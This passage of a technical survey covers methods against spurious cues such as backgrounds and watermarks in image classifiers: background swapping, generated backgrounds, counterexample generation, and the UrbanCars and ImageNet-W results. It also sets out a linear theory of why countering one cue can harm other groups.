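The choice of mask matters more than how the masked area is filled. Filling it with the picture's average colour or with scrambled pixels, instead of using a generative network, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking every square that contained at least one pixel of bird also did little harm, although it leaves a rim of the old background around the bird. But accuracy fell sharply when only squares completely filled by the bird counted as bird. Such masks miss wing tips and beaks, which then remain in the "empty" backgrounds.

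The method works only if the spurious cue is in the background. It would not remove a watermark printed across the bird, because the watermark would move with the bird to its new background.

### New backgrounds from a generative model

AutoBackSwap can only recombine backgrounds that are already in the training set. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generated new ones. Two existing models find and outline the bird without labelled masks. The image generator FLUX.1-Fill then paints four backgrounds around it from written descriptions, two of water and two of land. The program discards pictures in which it can no longer detect the bird.

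The network then undergoes contrastive training on pairs of pictures that show the same bird against different backgrounds, instead of two crops of one photograph. Finally, it learns the classes with group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the group with the highest current loss.

The full method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. But group DRO, which requires background labels for every training image, reached 91.6% without any generated images. Using generated images without the paired training gave 89.6%. The new backgrounds therefore added little on Waterbirds. They seem to have helped more on MetaShift, where the task was to tell cats from dogs in unfamiliar surroundings. The full method reached 81.7% there, compared with 67.1% for group DRO alone and 78.3% for the best earlier method.

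### Letting the network's own mistakes choose the edit

Both of these methods require someone to suspect the background. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, start from a trained network instead and look for whatever changes its answer:

1. Choose a training image and a class other than its own.
2. Let a generative model alter the image until the network predicts the chosen class.
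3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has, give the new image the new label. If not, keep the old label.
5. Add the new images to the training set, retrain the network and repeat.

Suppose a network recognises smiling faces by a copyright tag in the corner. To change the network's prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling", the generative model removes the tag. The teacher labels the edited picture as smiling, and it goes into the training set with that label. The teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't need to identify the tag.

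In an experiment with this tag, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. On tissue images where the hospital was the spurious cue, it rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. Random edits by a similar generative model, with no teacher, reached 63.1% in the tag experiment and 55.3% on the tissue images.

These gains depend on the teacher and the generative model. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone who had such data could use it to train the classifier directly. A human teacher also worked well, but Bender and colleagues tested this only on simple artificial pictures of squares. With a teacher that answered at random, the network did no better than guessing. On the tissue images, three other generative methods either failed to improve accuracy or lowered it.

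### UrbanCars and the watermark on cartons

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but real photographs often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced two datasets to study what happens when there are multiple cues.

UrbanCars has 8,000 training images in two classes, "urban car" (such as sedans and hatchbacks) and "country car" (such as trucks and vans). Li and colleagues pasted each car onto the centre of a street or country scene and put a second object to its right. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses. The background matches the class in 95% of the images, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images.

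The other dataset, ImageNet-W, came from a cue that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. None of the validation photographs of cartons has one. Li and colleagues laid a semi-transparent Chinese watermark over every validation photograph and compared accuracy with and without it:

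| Training of ResNet-50 | Fall in accuracy | Rise in share of images classified as cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Mixup | 18.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Cutout | 18.0 points | 2.9 points |
| AugMix | 16.8 points | 2.6 points |
| CutMix | 14.8 points | 1.9 points |

All four standard methods reduced the damage, but none removed it. How they rank is uncertain because Li and colleagues also report, in another table, a fall of 12.3 points for Mixup and 19.5 for CutMix.

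The carton shortcut explains only part of the fall in accuracy. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, but the share of images classified as "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark also covers part of every picture, which probably causes many of the other mistakes.

### When countering one cue makes another more harmful

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy on UrbanCars falls when the background, the second object or both don't match the car, compared with accuracy on images distributed like the training set. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

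| Training | Background disagrees | Object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Mixup | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| Cutout | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| AugMix | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Painting over the car or its surroundings | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix more than halved the accuracy drop caused by a misleading object but tripled the drop caused by a misleading background. The background drop may have grown because a pasted rectangle containing only road still adds to the "urban car" share of the mixed label.

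Methods that use labels for one of the cues instead of changing the images had the same problem. When group DRO received only the background labels, the loss from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the loss from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9.

Li and colleagues then countered three cues in ImageNet, one at a time, by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on both original and altered photographs. The table's background column gives the drop in accuracy when each object has a background from a random class instead of its own class. The texture column gives the drop on stylised images.

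| Augmentation | Loss from watermark | Rise in accuracy on cartons from watermark | Loss from texture | Loss from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Style transfer | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background replacement | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each augmentation reduced the loss from its own cue, most clearly for watermarks. Style transfer and background replacement increased the effect of the watermark on cartons from 30 to 36 points, since both leave it visible. This is weak evidence of harm, because the validation set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so a six-point change is three photographs. The changes in the background column are also small. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that countering one cue can make another more harmful.

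Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which has a separate last layer for each augmentation and one for unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which kind of change an image shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The method avoided the trade-off in both tables, but someone has to know every cue and supply an augmentation for it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, found that spurious cues also differ in strength. They trained networks on a subset of ImageNet and tested them on images with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Networks did worse when backgrounds had predicted the class during training than when watermarks had, and networks trained with both cues fell in between. They infer that removing a weak cue could make a network rely more on a strong one, but they didn't remove a cue to test this.

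### Why some groups get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation that doesn't require reliance on the remaining cue to grow. The theory makes these assumptions:

- Every cue has two values, and each either agrees with the label or disagrees with it.
- For a given label, the cues are independent of each other, and the two classes are equally common.
- The model is linear, and training with the logarithmic loss on unlimited data has reached the best weights.
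- The augmentation completely randomises the chosen cues in every training image and changes nothing else.

If a cue agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images, it then contributes evidence equal to its log-odds:

s = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The contributions can be added because the cues are independent for a given label. A cue that the augmentation randomises agrees with the label half the time, so its contribution is ln(1) = 0. The margin for an image is the core cue's contribution, plus those of the spurious cues that agree with the label, minus those of the spurious cues that disagree. The model classifies the image correctly if the margin is positive.

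Suppose the core cue, the bird, agrees with the label in 88% of training images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. The log-odds of agreement are 1.99, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives the margins for images in which the bird agrees with the label.

| Cues that augmentation randomises | Both spurious cues agree | Only watermark reversed | Only background reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
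| None | +7.13 | +2.74 | +1.25 | −3.15 |
| Background | +4.19 | −0.21 | +4.19 | −0.21 |
| Watermark | +4.94 | +4.94 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Both | +1.99 | +1.99 | +1.99 | +1.99 |

Without augmentation, an image with only its watermark reversed has a margin of 1.99 + 2.94 − 2.20 = +2.74. Randomising the background removes the 2.94 and leaves a margin of −0.21, so the model now misclassifies this group. The watermark has the same effect as before, but without the background, the bird's contribution of 1.99 is too small to outweigh it.

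The lowest margin in the row nevertheless rises from −3.15 to −0.21. Alavi proves that randomising another cue always raises the lowest margin, so worst-group accuracy can't fall under these assumptions. It may not rise either, and in this example it stays at zero until the augmentation randomises both cues.

Randomising only some of the spurious cues can be enough. The model classifies all groups correctly when the core cue's log-odds exceed the summed log-odds of the remaining spurious cues. If the watermark agreed with the label in only 85% of images, its log-odds would be 1.73, and randomising the background alone would be enough.

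Many training recipes keep the original photographs alongside the edited ones, which violates the last assumption. If the program edits only half the images, the background still agrees with the label in 72.5% of the training set and contributes 0.97 to the margin. Images with only the watermark reversed then have a margin of +0.76 and are still classified correctly, but the lowest margin falls from −0.21 to −1.17. In Alavi's simulations, editing half the images caused only 35% of the predicted losses.

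### Do real networks follow the theory?

Deep networks aren't linear, so Alavi tested the predictions on composed images, in which the experimenter controls every cue. One test added a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating to CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. Each of these four cues matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Randomising all four cues raised it to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that a network could reach from the animals alone.

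When the augmentation covered only some of the cues, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where it randomised a helpful cue but left a misleading one in place. Of the statistically significant changes across all groups, 97.6% went in the predicted direction.

The theory predicted no change for groups whose reversed cues the augmentation had already randomised, but they lost 8.5 points. In the theory, every image in these groups has a reliable core cue, whereas a real network can't recognise every cat. In some of the photographs where it couldn't, the network had been getting the right answer from the spurious cues.

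The other test added a copyright watermark to Waterbirds-style images and used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. As in the worked example, the background matched the label in 95% of the images and the watermark matched it in 90%.

| Cues that augmentation randomises | Only watermark reversed | Only background reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not reported | 93.4% |
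| Watermark | not reported | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Here the losses were only 4 to 6 points, while worst-group accuracy rose by 19 to 27 points. The pretrained network already recognised birds well, so it relied less on the spurious cues. For a network like this, countering one cue is worthwhile even if others remain. The cat and dog experiment is a reason for more caution with a network trained from scratch on a difficult task.

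### Edits that change the true class

An editing program may turn a gull into a sparrow while it replaces the lake, and the picture still goes into training as "waterbird". Alavi's model shows how many such edits training can tolerate. If the core cue agrees with the label in a share p of the images and a share δ of the edits reverse it, its reliability falls to p − δ(2p − 1). All groups remain correct as long as

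δ < (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1)

where R is the sum of the log-odds of the cues that the augmentation doesn't randomise, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ) converts that sum back into a probability.

With p = 0.88 again, if the augmentation randomises both spurious cues, R is 0, σ(R) is 0.5, and the limit is 0.38/0.76 = 50%. If it leaves a watermark that agrees in 85% of images, the limit falls to 0.03/0.76, or about 4%. If the watermark agrees in 90%, the worst group is wrong even without faulty edits. Faulty edits make the object a less reliable cue, so they matter most when the model can still use another cue instead.

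The experiment with birds and watermarks confirmed this. Alavi made some edits faulty by replacing the bird with one of the other class and keeping the old label. When the augmentation randomised only the background, making 5% of the edits faulty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When it randomised both the background and the watermark, worst-group accuracy was still 96.9% with 10% faulty edits. Reaching 96.9% required a change to the training, because a penalty for giving the original and edited pictures different answers had lowered worst-group accuracy to 85.9%. The penalty makes sense for good edits, but with a faulty edit it trains the network to ignore the bird.

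The formula had predicted limits of 10% and 50% for this experiment, but accuracy broke down much earlier. Only 21% of the birds were waterbirds, and correcting the formula for unequal classes gives limits of 3% and 21%, close to what happened. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. When the four cues were added to images of cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp limit.

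The most extreme result came from a simulation in which the core cue and the remaining spurious cues otherwise matched the label in every training example. One faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. After that edit, only the spurious cues still fitted every example. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance of such errors.

Inspecting a random sample of edits gives an estimate of the share that are faulty. If 50 sampled edits contain no faults, the true share is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That is enough to show that the share is under the 21% limit, but showing that it is under the 3% limit would take about 100 faultless edits.

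### Exact edits and generated edits

The best results come from exact edits, made using the separate layers that the images were composed from. On six datasets, Alavi compared these with edits made by a generative model. For the generated edits, Alavi first used other models to describe the pictures that were difficult for the network and those it classified confidently, and to suggest which differences to edit. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

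| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Last-layer retraining with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.2% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| Spawrious, one background per breed | 55.1% | not possible | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, two backgrounds per breed | 34.1% | not possible | 46.5% | 44.1% |
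| CelebA (blond hair) | 44.8% | not possible | 42.8% | 89.9% |

Exact edits beat last-layer retraining on all three datasets that allow them. On UrbanCars they also removed most of the trade-off between the two cues, with losses of 0.5 points from a misleading background and 2.1 from a misleading object. But these edits repeat the process that created the dataset. Ordinary photographs have no separate layers, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what a user can expect.

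Generated edits helped on five datasets, but on the three with exact edits they recovered only part of the possible gain. They failed to change the cue more often than they damaged the object. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits switched the background between the two kinds, although some were meant to do something else, such as add a sailboat. In the training images, the edits altered at most 0.3% of the objects.

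Protecting the object with a mask was essential. In a trial without one, a popular editing model redrew the object in at least 75% of the pictures from the three datasets with exact edits, and the automatic checker accepted many of these altered pictures. The generative models were also much better at replacing backgrounds than at adding or removing watermarks, which succeeded in at most 9% of attempts. On CelebA, they had difficulty changing a person's gender without also changing the hair or identity, and two of the three runs produced no usable edits.

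Yadav and colleagues got a much better result on Waterbirds with generated backgrounds, 92.5% compared with 80.0% here. They knew that the relevant backgrounds were water and land, wrote descriptions of both, and used group labels in training. AutoBackSwap did about as well with backgrounds from the existing photographs, so a better image generator may matter less than knowing which cue to change.

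### What someone has to know beforehand

The methods differ in how much they need to know about the spurious cue:

| Method | Knowledge about the cue | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBackSwap | It is in the background | A few hundred rough masks |
| Random watermarks | It is a watermark, and roughly what it looks like | None |
| Generated backgrounds | Which backgrounds go with which class | Group labels for training |
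| Edits chosen from the network's answers | None | A teacher who recognises the true class, and a reliable generative model |

A watermark's appearance strongly affects how much networks respond to it. Li and colleagues found that a watermark of the English word "shortcut" lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.4 points, while its Chinese equivalent lowered it by almost 27.

Every method needs some outside knowledge. If the bird and the background agree with the label equally often in training, the images alone can't show whether the label refers to the bird or the habitat. A picture of a gull in a forest should be labelled "water" if the label refers to the bird and "land" if it refers to the habitat. Alavi proves that a classifier's accuracies on such pictures under the two meanings always add up to 100%, so improving one lowers the other. A mask, a teacher or a written description of the object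 specifies which meaning is intended.
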